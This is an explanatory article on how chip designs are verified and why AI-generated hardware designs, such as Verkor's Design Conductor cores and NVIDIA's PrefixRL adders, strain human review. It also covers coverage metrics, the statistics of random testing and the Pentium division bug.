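# Verifying AI-generated hardware designs that human engineers cannot fully review

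## How chips are designed and checked

Hardware verification means establishing, before a factory makes a chip, that the design does what people want. Engineers describe a digital chip in code, software turns the code into a drawing of transistors and wires, and a factory prints the drawing in silicon. Mistakes can enter at every step, so a person or a program checks the result of each step. AI systems now write some of the code, and they produce more than engineers can read closely, so checks that don't require a person to read the code matter more.

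### One adder, from specification to silicon

A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers begins as a specification, a statement of what the design must do. The sum can take up 33 bits, so someone has to choose whether the circuit outputs the extra bit or drops it, and only people can check that choice. *The Trust Problem*, by Reddi and Tschand, part of a course on AI and chip design, treats the adder as the easy case because anyone can compute the right answer and compare it with the circuit's output. Specifications for larger systems are mostly prose, which different engineers read differently. When such a system gives a surprising output, either the circuit or someone's reading of the specification may be wrong.

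A designer next writes register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes what the circuit stores and computes in each tick of its clock. In SystemVerilog, the dominant language, the adder takes one line: `assign sum = a + b;`. A program scans the code for common mistakes. Verification engineers, usually a separate team from the designers, then simulate it with a testbench, which is code that feeds in pairs of numbers and compares each output with that of a trusted program called a reference model. For the adder, the reference model can be ordinary software addition. The team may also run a proof tool on the RTL. Once the tests have exercised enough of the design (a measure called coverage) and no serious bug remains open, the engineers freeze the RTL. Any later change needs formal approval and new checks.

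Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. In a 32-bit adder, each column of the sum has three input bits: one from each number and a carry from the column to its right. The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and the outgoing carry is 1 when at least two are. Thirty-two of these columns in a row make a working but slow adder, because a carry may have to pass through every column before the top bit settles. Faster adders compute the carries in parallel but use more gates. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes synthesis tools that try thousands of alternative circuits and trade off speed, area and power.

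The netlist for the adder has perhaps a few hundred gates with machine-generated names, and engineers do not normally read it. They rely on equivalence checking, in which another program proves that the netlist and the RTL always give the same outputs for the same inputs. They repeat the check after each later step that rewrites the gates, because the tools can introduce errors.

Other software places every gate on the chip and draws the wires. The result is a geometric drawing called the layout, usually stored as a GDSII file. One program checks the layout's shapes against the factory's design rules, whose manuals can run past 1,000 pages. Another extracts a netlist from the layout and compares it with the netlist the layout was made from. Timing software adds up the delay along every path to check that signals arrive in time, which at a clock rate of 5 gigahertz means within 0.2 nanoseconds.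 When the layout passes all these checks, the company sends it to the factory. Engineers call this step the tape-out, because the file was once delivered on magnetic tape.

The first chips come back two to four months later. Test machines apply thousands of input patterns to each, mainly to find manufacturing defects. Meanwhile, engineers run the first samples on circuit boards and look for design errors that all the earlier checks missed.

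### Why hardware gets more checking than software

A software company can fix a bug by sending users an update, but a chip company cannot rewire chips it has already sold. Sometimes firmware, the low-level software that ships with a chip, can work around the fault. Otherwise the company must accept the fault or make new chips. A recall can be very expensive. Reddi and Tschand put the cost to Intel of a division bug in its 1994 Pentium processor at $475 million.

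Even a bug found before any chips are sold can be expensive, because fixing it may require new masks. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a chip needs many. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura, who heads the mask-software company D2S, recalled chips needing over 100 masks before a newer printing method reduced the number. *Design Conductor 2.0*, by Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) of Verkor, a company whose AI system designs chips, estimates that a full set for a leading 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million. That cost matters less to a firm that sells millions of processors than to one with a small market. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant on the same panel as Fujimura, gave the example of new electronics for the fleet of 19 B-2 bombers, which would need only 19 chips and some spares.

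According to Wong and colleagues, the first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and most teams schedule time for several versions. Designers also scatter unused gates across the layout so that a small logic fix can use them and require new masks for only part of the chip. A larger fix can require a full new set of masks and delay the chip by months. A bug that reaches manufacture rarely ends a project, but it costs far more to fix than the same bug in the RTL, where an engineer edits some code and reruns the tests.

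That difference in price explains why checking takes up so much of a chip project, though the share depends on whether one counts money, effort or time. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites the common estimate that verification is over half of total spending. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of project effort, and the 604 participants in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported that it takes roughly half of project time. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has some interest in making verification look like a large part of the work.

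The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated a lower share for verification. Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that the total included $154 million for verification, about 21%, and $314 million for software. Without software, verification's share is about 37%. The consultancy assumed a company that develops everything from scratch, but most companies license or reuse large parts and must still check that the whole works. "Over half" probably describes engineers' time on the hardware fairly but is too high as a share of a finished product's cost.

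### Counting the states

Trying every case would take too long, even for the adder, which has no memory and whose output depends only on its 64 input bits. Those bits have 2^64 possible combinations, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 585 years.

Memory makes a circuit much harder to check. If the designer adds a register that keeps a running total, the output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Each bit of the register is stored in a flip-flop, a small circuit that captures one bit at a tick of the clock and holds it until the next tick. The state of a circuit is the content of all its stored bits at one moment. One stored bit allows two states, two allow four, and n allow up to 2^n.

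Reddi and Tschand estimate the number of possible states of a simple processor. Its 32 registers of 32 bits hold 1,024 bits, and one kilobyte of cache (fast memory on the chip) holds another 8,192. They round the total up to 10,000 bits to allow for the remaining parts, which gives 2^10,000 states, a number with just over 3,000 digits. A machine that had tested a billion states per second since the beginning of the universe would have tested about 2^88 of them.

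Real simulators are far slower than that. Wong and colleagues describe emulators, which are large banks of reprogrammable chips that imitate a design. Emulators run at about 50 megahertz, a thousand times faster than software simulators. By those figures, a software simulator runs about 50,000 clock cycles per second and takes about five and a half hours to simulate one second of a 1-gigahertz chip's operation.

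A circuit with n stored bits has at most 2^n states, but it may not reach all of them. A counter that runs from zero to nine needs four flip-flops, which could hold sixteen values, but a correct counter never reaches the last six. A proof about a circuit also doesn't have to check its states one at a time. A proof that a 32-bit adder works doesn't have to go through all 2^64 pairs of inputs, just as a proof in algebra doesn't have to go through every number. Still, a few thousand stored bits are enough to make trying every state infeasible, and any processor has more than that.

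### Two questions about a design

People who check a design want to know two things. Does it do everything they asked of it? And does it do anything else?

For the bare adder these are almost the same question. Its specification fixes every output bit for every possible input, so a circuit that meets it can't do anything extra at the level of ones and zeros. Most specifications leave a lot of behaviour undefined. The engineers who specify a network chip may describe in detail how it should treat valid packets of data and write nothing about malformed ones. A chip could then handle every valid packet correctly and do something harmful with the rest. Similarly, an adder with a forgotten test connection that copies its inputs to an outside pin could still do everything its engineers asked for, but if the inputs were parts of an encryption key, it would expose them.

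Even a complete list of correct outputs leaves out physical behaviour such as timing. The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre let attackers extract data by measuring timing, although the hardware worked as designed.

The two questions also need different evidence. A thousand correct sums are some evidence that the adder adds correctly, but very little evidence that it has no stray connection, because nobody checked the pin during those tests.

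### What human review adds

A human reader can help with both questions. An engineer who finds a register with no counterpart in the specification can ask what it is for, even if no test fails. The engineer can also judge whether the customer wanted the 33rd bit dropped, or whether an odd output matters to anyone. Experience helps engineers decide where to look. Wong and colleagues note that design companies use records of earlier projects to choose which rare situations to test, and that the last tenth of the test cases can take weeks of such work. Reddi and Tschand stress the value of having separate teams write the design and its tests. If one person writes both, the same misreading of the specification can go into each, and the tests will pass.

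Nobody has ever reviewed a modern chip completely. In the 1970s, technicians cut layouts by hand out of red film, and a person could still look over the whole drawing. Synopsys, now one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, released the first commercial synthesis tool in 1987, and engineers have since relied on netlists they do not read. AMD's MI455X, a current AI processor, has 320 billion transistors. Looking at one per second would take about ten thousand years. Much of such a chip is the same small block repeated, but no team reviews it transistor by transistor.

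The RTL is shorter, but Wong and colleagues estimate that in most large chips only 20 to 30% of it is custom work by the company's own designers. Much of the rest is licensed from outside suppliers, who have done their own checking. They also say that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year, while designers' productivity grows by about 20%.

In a Siemens EDA survey, announced in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips reported a first version good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. This figure does not measure how many design errors reviewers miss, because companies also make new versions to fix power, timing or firmware problems. The sample also leaned towards processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Some failures have no single faulty part for a reviewer to find. Siemens EDA's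 *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail because of interactions nobody had written down, even though each block is correct and the formal proofs have passed.

Three kinds of checks can do part of a human reviewer's work. Simulation runs the design on many inputs, compares the results with those of a reference model, and measures how much of the design the tests have exercised. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design matches a trusted circuit, or has a stated property, for all inputs and within stated assumptions. Trojan detection searches for hardware trojans, which are circuits that someone has hidden in a design to do harm, usually only under a rare condition.

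## What AI systems now design and how much of it people review

How hard an AI-made design is to check depends largely on what the AI could change. Some systems only move finished parts around a chip, and an engineer can compare the new layout with the original netlist. Others rearrange the inside of a circuit whose correct outputs are already known, such as an adder, which can be checked against ordinary addition. The newest systems produce a whole design, including its tests, from a short written request, so engineers may have little except that request to compare the design with.

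### Moving parts without changing the logic

The position of each part on a chip matters because long wires slow signals and use more power. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program, later named AlphaChip, that positions macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. The program places macros on a grid one at a time and learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Conventional software then fits the small gates around the macros, and the layout is scored, with lower scores for long wires or crowding. Google reported that within six hours the program produced layouts as good as its engineers' or better. Google has since used the method in several generations of its TPU processors for AI.

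Moving a memory does not change what the chip computes, so engineers can run the usual layout checks on an AlphaChip layout without needing to know why AlphaChip put each memory where it did.

Researchers have long disputed whether AlphaChip beats other methods. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from Google's partly public code and tested it on open designs. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), the group found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not first trained the method on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early. Google did not release a pre-trained version until 2024, after the San Diego tests.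 *Nature*, which had published the original paper, reviewed it a second time and let it stand with an addendum. The TPUs show that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture, but outsiders cannot check whether they beat those of rival tools, because they cannot run those tools on Google's private designs.

NVIDIA has automated a similar job on a smaller scale. Whenever a factory introduces a new process, chip companies must redraw their standard cells, the 2,500 to 3,000 small gate layouts that tools use to build everything else. At NVIDIA's 2026 GTC conference, its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said this used to take eight people about ten months, and that a program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU (reported in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*). He said NVCell's cells match or beat the human ones on size, power and delay. According to *How Nvidia Uses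 AI to Design Chips*, NVCell learns partly from a checker that flags violations of the factory's rules, and it earns a reward for each violation it clears.

### New circuits for a known function

Another NVIDIA program, PrefixRL, redesigns the carry logic inside adders. In a fast adder, each column of the sum first works out two bits. The first, g, is 1 if both input bits are 1, so that the column creates a carry by itself. The second, p, is 1 if exactly one input bit is 1, so that the column passes on a carry arriving from its right. Two neighbouring groups of columns can then act as one. If the left group has the values (g, p) and the right group has (g′, p′), together they have

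(g OR (p AND g′), p AND p′).

A carry leaves the pair if the left group creates one, or if the right group creates one and the left group passes it on.

This rule is associative, like ordinary addition, where (1 + 2) + 3 equals 1 + (2 + 3). A designer can therefore combine the columns in any grouping and get the same carries, but the grouping affects the circuit's speed and size. For a 64-bit adder, a simple chain needs 63 combinations one after another, while a tree finishes in six levels but takes more gates and wires. There are far more arrangements between these extremes than anyone could try.

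*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2021) used a reinforcement learning program to search for better adder circuits. At each step, the program inserts or removes one point where the circuit combines carry signals. Other software then restores any connection the adder still needs, so the circuit always adds correctly, and a synthesis tool measures its area and delay. At 64 bits, the best adders were up to 30.2% smaller than earlier designs of the same speed. NVIDIA said in 2022 that its Hopper GPU contained nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by AI.

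At the 2026 conference, Dally called PrefixRL's output "totally bizarre designs that no human would ever come up with", but said they were 20 or 30% better than human ones. He explained in PC Gamer that the program looks for an adder that just meets its speed target and is otherwise as small and low-power as possible, so "better" here refers to size and power. He gave no further data on stage, though the range fits the 2021 result.

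Engineers can easily check an adder with a bizarre arrangement of gates without understanding the arrangement, because the correct sum is known and equivalence checking can prove that the netlist always produces it. Checking is harder when a circuit's function depends on its physical behaviour, as in radio-frequency chips.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose edits to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. Novikov and colleagues applied it to the RTL for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit, which Google's engineers had already optimised heavily. The system removed some bits that the circuit did not need. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google planned to include the change in an upcoming TPU. The designers could review this edit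 because it was short and in a language they use every day. The gain was modest, since ordinary synthesis software found the same saving independently.

### A processor core from 219 words

Verkor gave its system, Design Conductor, much more freedom. For the first version, Krishna and colleagues wrote a 219-word request for a small processor core, which they named VerCore. They specified the basic integer instructions of RISC-V, an open standard for processors, plus multiplication. They also asked for a five-stage pipeline, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and a clock rate of 1.6 gigahertz. Design Conductor also had the RISC-V manuals, open-source layout software and, as a reference model, the RISC-V simulator Spike.

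The system, which coordinates many language-model sessions, then ran for about 12 hours without human help. It began with a written design proposal, which it reviewed before writing any RTL. In one review, an AI session traced the multiplier through seven scenarios, cycle by cycle, and approved it with "minor concerns". On a human team, senior engineers would do this review.

Design Conductor next wrote the RTL and a testbench for each module. Once the modules passed, it joined them, ran test programs on the simulated core and compared every change to the core's registers and memory with Spike's record. In one run, the third register write was wrong. The system found that the core had executed an instruction just after a jump instead of discarding it. Comparison with a reference model easily catches this kind of bug, which is easy to miss when reading RTL.

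After the tests passed, the system rewrote parts of the RTL for speed and took several variants to layout. The best ran at 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the target, and Krishna and colleagues compare its benchmark score with a low-end Intel laptop processor's from 2011. All these results come from software. The layout uses ASAP7, a 7-nanometre design kit that academics created for research, and no factory makes chips from it. "Tape-out ready" therefore means that the system finished a layout file. A real chip would need a new layout for a real manufacturing process. The paper's title also calls the core "Linux-capable", but the request covered only part of what Linux normally needs on RISC-V.

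Krishna and colleagues report that the system's models sometimes reasoned about RTL as if it were ordinary software, in which lines run one after another. In one case, the system wrongly expected fewer dependent lines of code to make the circuit faster, until a timing report showed otherwise. The request also had to be very exact. Without the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, Design Conductor sometimes produced a much slower processor. Such a processor could still pass the tests by matching Spike on every instruction, so only someone who knew what the customer wanted would object.

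Some people in the industry doubted how much the system had designed, because the language models' training data probably included open RISC-V cores. Krishna and colleagues later called this point "specious" in a footnote, without arguing against it. It deserves a better answer, because five-stage RISC-V pipelines are a standard student exercise, many are public, and nobody has shown how much of VerCore resembles them. But the objection is about the system's capability and does not make checking less necessary, since a core assembled from pieces of existing designs can still mishandle a jump, as VerCore did at first.

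### An 80-hour accelerator

The second version of Verkor's system provides stronger evidence of original design. Krishna and colleagues asked Design Conductor 2.0 to design VerTQ, a circuit that carries out TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data a language model stores about the text it has read so far. Google publicised the method in March 2026, and the Verkor team knows of no earlier hardware for it. The system could have learned from existing designs for parts of the circuit, such as floating-point arithmetic, but it could not have copied the whole.

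The request was about a page long and came with the TurboQuant references and an existing software version. It left most of the architecture open but fixed a clock rate of 125 megahertz and a particular target FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It also ruled out any error handling, which may be reasonable for a demonstration but leaves the circuit's behaviour undefined whenever something goes wrong.

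In about 80 hours, Design Conductor chose an architecture, wrote the RTL and its tests, connected the simulated circuit to a widely used program for running language models, and fitted the design to the FPGA. The larger of two versions has 5,129 floating-point arithmetic units and uses about 1.9 million lookup tables, the small configurable elements that perform an FPGA's logic. Krishna and colleagues report that it shrinks the stored data by a factor of 4.3.

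Verkor does not report running VerTQ on a physical board. Design tools mapped it to the FPGA and calculated that it would meet its clock rate. The functional tests, run in simulation, included all 36 layers of a small language model but only 64 tokens (pieces of words) of text, because Verkor had too few servers for a longer run. VerTQ's area of 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre TSMC process is an estimate.

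VerTQ was also harder to compare with its reference model than a processor or an adder. The hardware does some calculations at lower precision than the software version, so the two give slightly different numbers even when the circuit works as intended. Design Conductor had to trace each difference to its cause. Most were reasonable trades of accuracy for lower cost, according to Krishna and colleagues, but one came from a bug, a formula for exponentials with too much error in some cases. Design Conductor, which made the design, also did much of the work of deciding which differences were acceptable.

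The same paper describes an encryption core, a floating-point adder and a new feature for a network switch. Engineers supplied several pages of instructions for the switch, so the AI's autonomy varied a good deal between projects. Krishna and colleagues say they tried "many design tasks" and chose four to present, but they don't say how many failed.

### Company claims and independent tests

A benchmark from November 2026 suggests that failures are common. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six AI agents on 24 digital and 9 analogue circuits, which they had to take from specification to layout. Separate programs then checked the function and the physical design. Across 396 runs, only 25.0% of the digital submissions and 35.2% of the analogue ones passed. Some agents had trouble keeping a working version while trying to improve it, or repairing a fault they had diagnosed. Verkor's purpose-built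 system may well be better than these agents, but a company can choose to report only its best run, whereas the benchmark counts every run.

Unlike Verkor, the start-up Architect Labs has run its design on physical hardware. *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, the company's announcement as carried by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, describes its Redwood accelerator as the world's first chip designed entirely by AI. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says that its AI system then produced all the RTL, tests, formal checks and firmware in under two weeks, and that the first RTL it loaded onto an FPGA had no defects. Redwood runs language models on the FPGA at 250 megahertz. The company advertises 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano at 1.9 times lower power, but these figures are projections for a Samsung process, not measurements of a manufactured chip. Since the same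 system wrote the design and its checks, the reliability of the no-defects claim depends on the quality of those checks.

*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), by Cheng, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that their AI software derived a RISC-V processor from examples of inputs and correct outputs in under five hours. The manufactured chip ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel 486 from the early 1990s. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview for investors from 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI and Broadcom taped out an AI chip called Jalapeño in about nine months, compared with the usual 18 to 24. The short schedule is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because Broadcom also has experienced engineers and a large stock of existing circuits.

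Suppliers of ordinary chip-design software are also building AI design tools. In March 2026, Synopsys (2026) presented a workflow in its AgentEngineer product line that writes RTL from natural language and a formal specification, scans the code for common mistakes, generates testbenches and repeats the verification until the design meets its targets. In September, Synopsys (2026) also announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build a model for chip design.

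In July, Synopsys (2026) advertised "up to 50X faster time-to-validated RTL", a figure that is hard to interpret. A footnote gives only the baseline, which is verification without AgentEngineer, and the release does not identify a design or give the number of trials. The September release, published in Design & Reuse as *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, applies the same factor of 50 to "verification closure", the point at which testing meets its targets. The time to reach that point may differ from the time to validated RTL. In October the product was still in trials, with more than 50 customer engagements and general availability planned for the end of 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Expands Agentic AI Across Semiconductor Design With AgentEngineer and Autopilot*.

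### Better, faster or too large to read

People sometimes call such designs superhuman. This can mean that a design beats human designs on a measured metric, that an AI produced it faster than people could, or that it is too large for a person to read. Each of these hinders review in a different way, and the evidence for each differs.

Improvements over existing designs are well documented for small circuits. PrefixRL's adders take less area, and Krishna and colleagues report that their floating-point adder reaches a higher clock rate than a commercial one on the same kind of FPGA, with slightly more logic. Experience becomes a poor guide for reviewers, because they would normally question an odd structure in a human design, but nearly everything in a PrefixRL adder is odd. When a circuit's function is known, engineers can instead prove that the design implements it. They often could not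 do this for a whole processor, but so far they haven't had to, because the whole designs that companies describe look fairly conventional. VerCore has a textbook pipeline, and Krishna and colleagues remark that the system rediscovered a feature of one of the first RISC processors. None of these projects has produced a complete chip that is both better than human designs and structured in a way engineers would find alien, though such a chip is to be expected.

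Speed is already a problem for reviewers. Someone who needs a week to read a core will fall behind a system that makes one in 12 hours. A review may also go out of date, because what an engineer learned from one version of a design may not hold for the next. When Verkor moved its encryption core from an FPGA to a 7-nanometre process, Design Conductor rebuilt the internal structure, which Krishna and colleagues say would take human engineers considerable, error-prone effort. Architect Labs says it can regenerate and recheck most of Redwood within 48 hours of a change to the specification.

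The gains in speed are less certain for large commercial chips. Verkor predicts that teams will tape out the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, but has not done so itself. NVIDIA, which has more experience with AI tools than most chip companies, still emulates its designs to make sure they work, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. Dally called verification the "long pole" in the schedule, the step that determines how long the whole project takes, and said NVIDIA hopes to use AI to shorten it.

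Size is the least new of the three, since engineers already rely on netlists they do not read. Much of VerTQ also consists of eight copies of the same unit. In a human team, whoever wrote a module understood it at the time, at least roughly, and can answer questions about it later, but when an AI writes the RTL, no person may ever have understood the module. Engineers can ask the AI, but when the Verkor team asked Design Conductor simple questions, such as how many floating-point units a design contained, it sometimes searched the whole codebase and took 20 minutes to answer.

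Krishna and colleagues write that "human review is the major bottleneck" for these large tasks. That is a striking admission from a company that sells autonomy, but they don't report how many hours people spent on review, how much of the RTL reviewers read or how many bugs reviewers found that the tests had missed. The only remedy they offer is for designers to think through the limits on power, performance and area before the system starts. That should save some rounds of redesign, but it does little to show whether the finished circuit is correct.

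Synopsys lets customers decide where people can intervene in AgentEngineer's work. Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys' AgentEngineer* describes "configurable checkpoints" at which a workflow can stop for a person. A checkpoint gives an engineer the chance to review the design but doesn't ensure that they do. An engineer given a million lines of new RTL will mostly read test results and coverage figures instead of the code.

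## Testing by simulation and measuring coverage

Engineers who rely on test results and coverage figures instead of reading the code need to know what those figures mean. A team can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the value of testing depends on how well engineers choose which ones to try.

### The test loop

Simulation is still the main way to check a chip's logic, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). Verification engineers write some tests by hand, each for one scenario. They produce many more by constrained random testing, in which a program generates random inputs that obey rules the engineers set.

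The feature that Verkor's system added to the network switch sums numbers from four incoming packets and sends out the totals. A packet triggers it by carrying a particular 32-bit code, followed by a count from 1 to 512 and a number from 0 to 3 that selects one of four adding units. Purely random bits would match the code about once in 4.3 billion tries, so unconstrained tests would almost never reach the feature. A constrained generator can write the code correctly and choose the count, the unit, the data and the arrival times at random.

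When the simulated design and the reference model give different outputs, someone has to work out whether the design, the reference model or the test is wrong. After many runs, the simulator reports coverage. Suppose it shows that two adding units never finished at the same moment, a case in which they are supposed to take turns. The engineers can make packets arrive closer together, or write a test for that case by hand, and then run everything again.

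Engineers keep simulating the design and measuring coverage until coverage reaches a target and new bugs are rare. The target is usually close to 100%, but engineers can exclude items they believe no input can reach. They call such an exclusion a waiver.

### What the coverage figures count

Line coverage is the share of lines of code that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes that occurred at the code's decisions, so an `if` needs one test where its condition holds and one where it doesn't. Toggle coverage is the share of signal bits that changed both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. A simulator can work out all three from the RTL alone. For functional coverage, engineers list situations that the specification makes important, such as a full buffer or two simultaneous requests, and the simulator counts how many occurred.

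A design can have full line coverage and still produce a wrong value. This line of SystemVerilog should output the absolute value of an 8-bit signed number:

`if (x < 0) y = -x; else y = x;`

Two tests of an 8-bit absolute-value circuit, with x set to 5 and −5, run all of the code and take both branches, and both give the correct answer, 5. But 8-bit signed numbers go from −128 to 127, so the circuit can't represent 128 and outputs −128 when x is −128.

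Toggle coverage would hint at the fault. The top bit of y is 1 only when y is negative, which happens only in the faulty case, so if the tests missed that case, the coverage report would list the bit as never having changed. An engineer might reason that an absolute value can't be negative, conclude that no input can set the bit, and waive the missing coverage. Functional coverage would expose the fault if the list of cases to test included the most negative input, but anyone who thought to include it would probably have written the code differently.

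All of these coverage figures would be the same even if the testbench never checked y. So although low coverage is good evidence that testing is incomplete, high coverage is much weaker evidence that the design is correct. Zheng and colleagues note that no single coverage measure can establish that verification is complete.

### What 918,000 passing tests show

Random testing would soon find the faulty 8-bit value, because it is one of only 256 possible values. In a 32-bit version of the same circuit, it would be one of about 4.3 billion. This difference matters for Verkor's floating-point adder, which takes two 32-bit numbers.

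Krishna and colleagues report that Design Conductor tested the adder on 918,000 input vectors, a mix of random pairs and corner cases, and spent most of its effort on this test suite. The tests covered about 5 in every 10^14 of the 2^64 possible pairs, even before counting the choice between adding and subtracting.

Random tests can still limit how often the adder is likely to be wrong, even if they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible input pairs. If the adder is wrong for a fraction p of all pairs, the probability that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3. If all 918,000 tests had been random and had passed, engineers could therefore be 95% confident that p was below about 3/918,000, or one pair in 306,000.

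Passing all 918,000 random tests would rule out any common fault in the adder, but it would still allow about 60 trillion input pairs that give wrong results. If the adder failed only when one of its inputs had one particular value, each test would have a 1 in 2^32 chance of hitting the fault, and all 918,000 together would have about a 0.02% chance. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 13 billion random tests.

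The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests, and uniformly random bits are a poor choice for a floating-point adder. Because each number has an exponent that sets its scale, about four-fifths of uniformly random pairs contain one number so much larger than the other that the correct sum is simply the larger number. These pairs barely test the logic that lines up and rounds the digits. Testers therefore generate many pairs of numbers similar in size and add corner cases such as zero, infinity and exact ties in rounding. The formula doesn't cover Design Conductor's corner cases, but they were probably more useful than the same number of random pairs, because arithmetic bugs tend to occur in such cases.

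Krishna and colleagues also give the amount of testing for their other three designs.

| Design | Tests in simulation | Source of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point adder | 918,000 input vectors | A model built on the NumPy software library |
| Encryption core | About 100,000 random vectors, plus published test vectors from the US standards institute NIST | A Python cryptography library |
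| Network switch | About 23,000 packets | Testbenches for the new feature |
| VerTQ accelerator | All 36 layers of a small language model, with 64 tokens of text | A Python version of the model |

The encryption core has 2^256 combinations of key and data, so its tests covered a far smaller fraction of the possible inputs than the adder's did, but they are stronger evidence that the main calculation is correct. The core implements AES, a standard cipher, with 160 copies of a table that replaces each byte with another. The table has 256 entries, so 100,000 random blocks would use every entry in every copy about 390 times. A wrong entry would always change the output when used, because each later step of AES is reversible and two different intermediate values therefore cannot lead to the same result. The strength of the evidence from a given number of tests depends on the circuit's structure,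 and a designer who knows that structure can conclude much more from the tests than from the formula alone.

The switch is harder to test because it has memory, so the order and timing of packets matter as well as their contents. Design Conductor mixed packet types and made receivers pause at awkward moments. Still, a real switch would handle 23,000 packets in a small fraction of a second, and a fault triggered by an unusual sequence of packets could easily take longer to appear.

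VerTQ's 64 tokens leave a more definite gap. Krishna and colleagues give 32,000 tokens as an example of a longer run. A circuit needs 15 bits to count that many tokens, and the top nine would stay at zero in a run of 64. A fault in the logic that handles those bits would go unnoticed. Toggle coverage would reveal this gap, but Krishna and colleagues report no coverage figures for any of the four designs.

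### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel's Pentium division bug very rarely caused errors, and it lay in a part of the design that engineers apparently believed no input could reach. The chip divided numbers by a form of long division in base 4. At each step it chose a digit from −2 to 2, subtracted that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied the result by 4. Because digits could be negative, the next digit could correct a slightly wrong choice, so the chip could look up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries using only the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor.

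Five entries in the Pentium's division lookup table held 0 instead of 2. When a division reached one of them, the chip subtracted nothing, and the remainder became too large for later digits to correct. Pratt (2005) calculated in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* that this affected about one in nine billion random double-precision divisions. Testing only 918,000 random divisions would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the bug.

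Pratt explains that designed tests can miss such a fault too, because even a thorough test suite, which tries to use every part of a design, leaves out parts that engineers consider unreachable. Measuring coverage of the circuit's existing parts would not have helped much either. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), the chip stored its table as a compact block of logic in which the missing entries had no transistors of their own. Tests could have exercised every row of that block without looking up a missing entry. A functional coverage list with all 2,048 entries would have shown the missing ones as untested, but an engineer who believed them unreachable would have waived them, as with the top bit of the absolute value.

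The error rate also depended heavily on the data. A divisor could reach the faulty entries only if, once scaled to between 1 and 2, it was just below 1.125, 1.3125, 1.5, 1.6875 or 1.875. Random numbers rarely meet this condition, but rounding in real calculations often produces numbers slightly below a whole number, and some of these do. For example, a number slightly below 3 scales to slightly below 1.5. When Pratt subtracted one millionth from small whole numbers and divided the results by each other, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. Intel had estimated that the average user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years.

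Intel's testers found the bug in May 1994, the year after the Pentium's release, and the company quietly corrected later chips. That October a mathematician, Thomas Nicely, noticed that his Pentium gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. This divisor is slightly less than 3 × 2^38, so it too scales to just below 1.5.

Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy five entries into the table. *Intel's $475 million error* gives a different cause, based on reading the table from a chip under a microscope. Sixteen entries were missing, 11 of them harmless, and their pattern fits a mathematical mistake about where the table's upper boundary should lie. Pratt had already suspected a mistake of this kind. Comparing the chip's table with the intended one would have caught entries dropped by a script, but it would have missed a wrong boundary because the intended table would have been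 wrong too.

### AI-written designs that pass their tests

AI-written RTL can pass its tests and still be wrong. In *RealBench*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested designs that GPT-4-Turbo had written for RTLLM v2, a set of 50 small design tasks. They ran the set's own testbenches, then used a formal tool to check whether each design always matched the reference circuit. Of the designs that passed the testbenches, 44.2% failed the formal check.

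This figure comes from one old model and very small circuits, which average 46 lines of code. It probably also overstates the number of real faults. The written specifications average only about 21 lines, and a design fails the formal check if it differs from the reference, even where the specification doesn't define the behavior. Even so, the testbenches had an average line coverage of 96.0%, so high coverage did not prevent a large gap.

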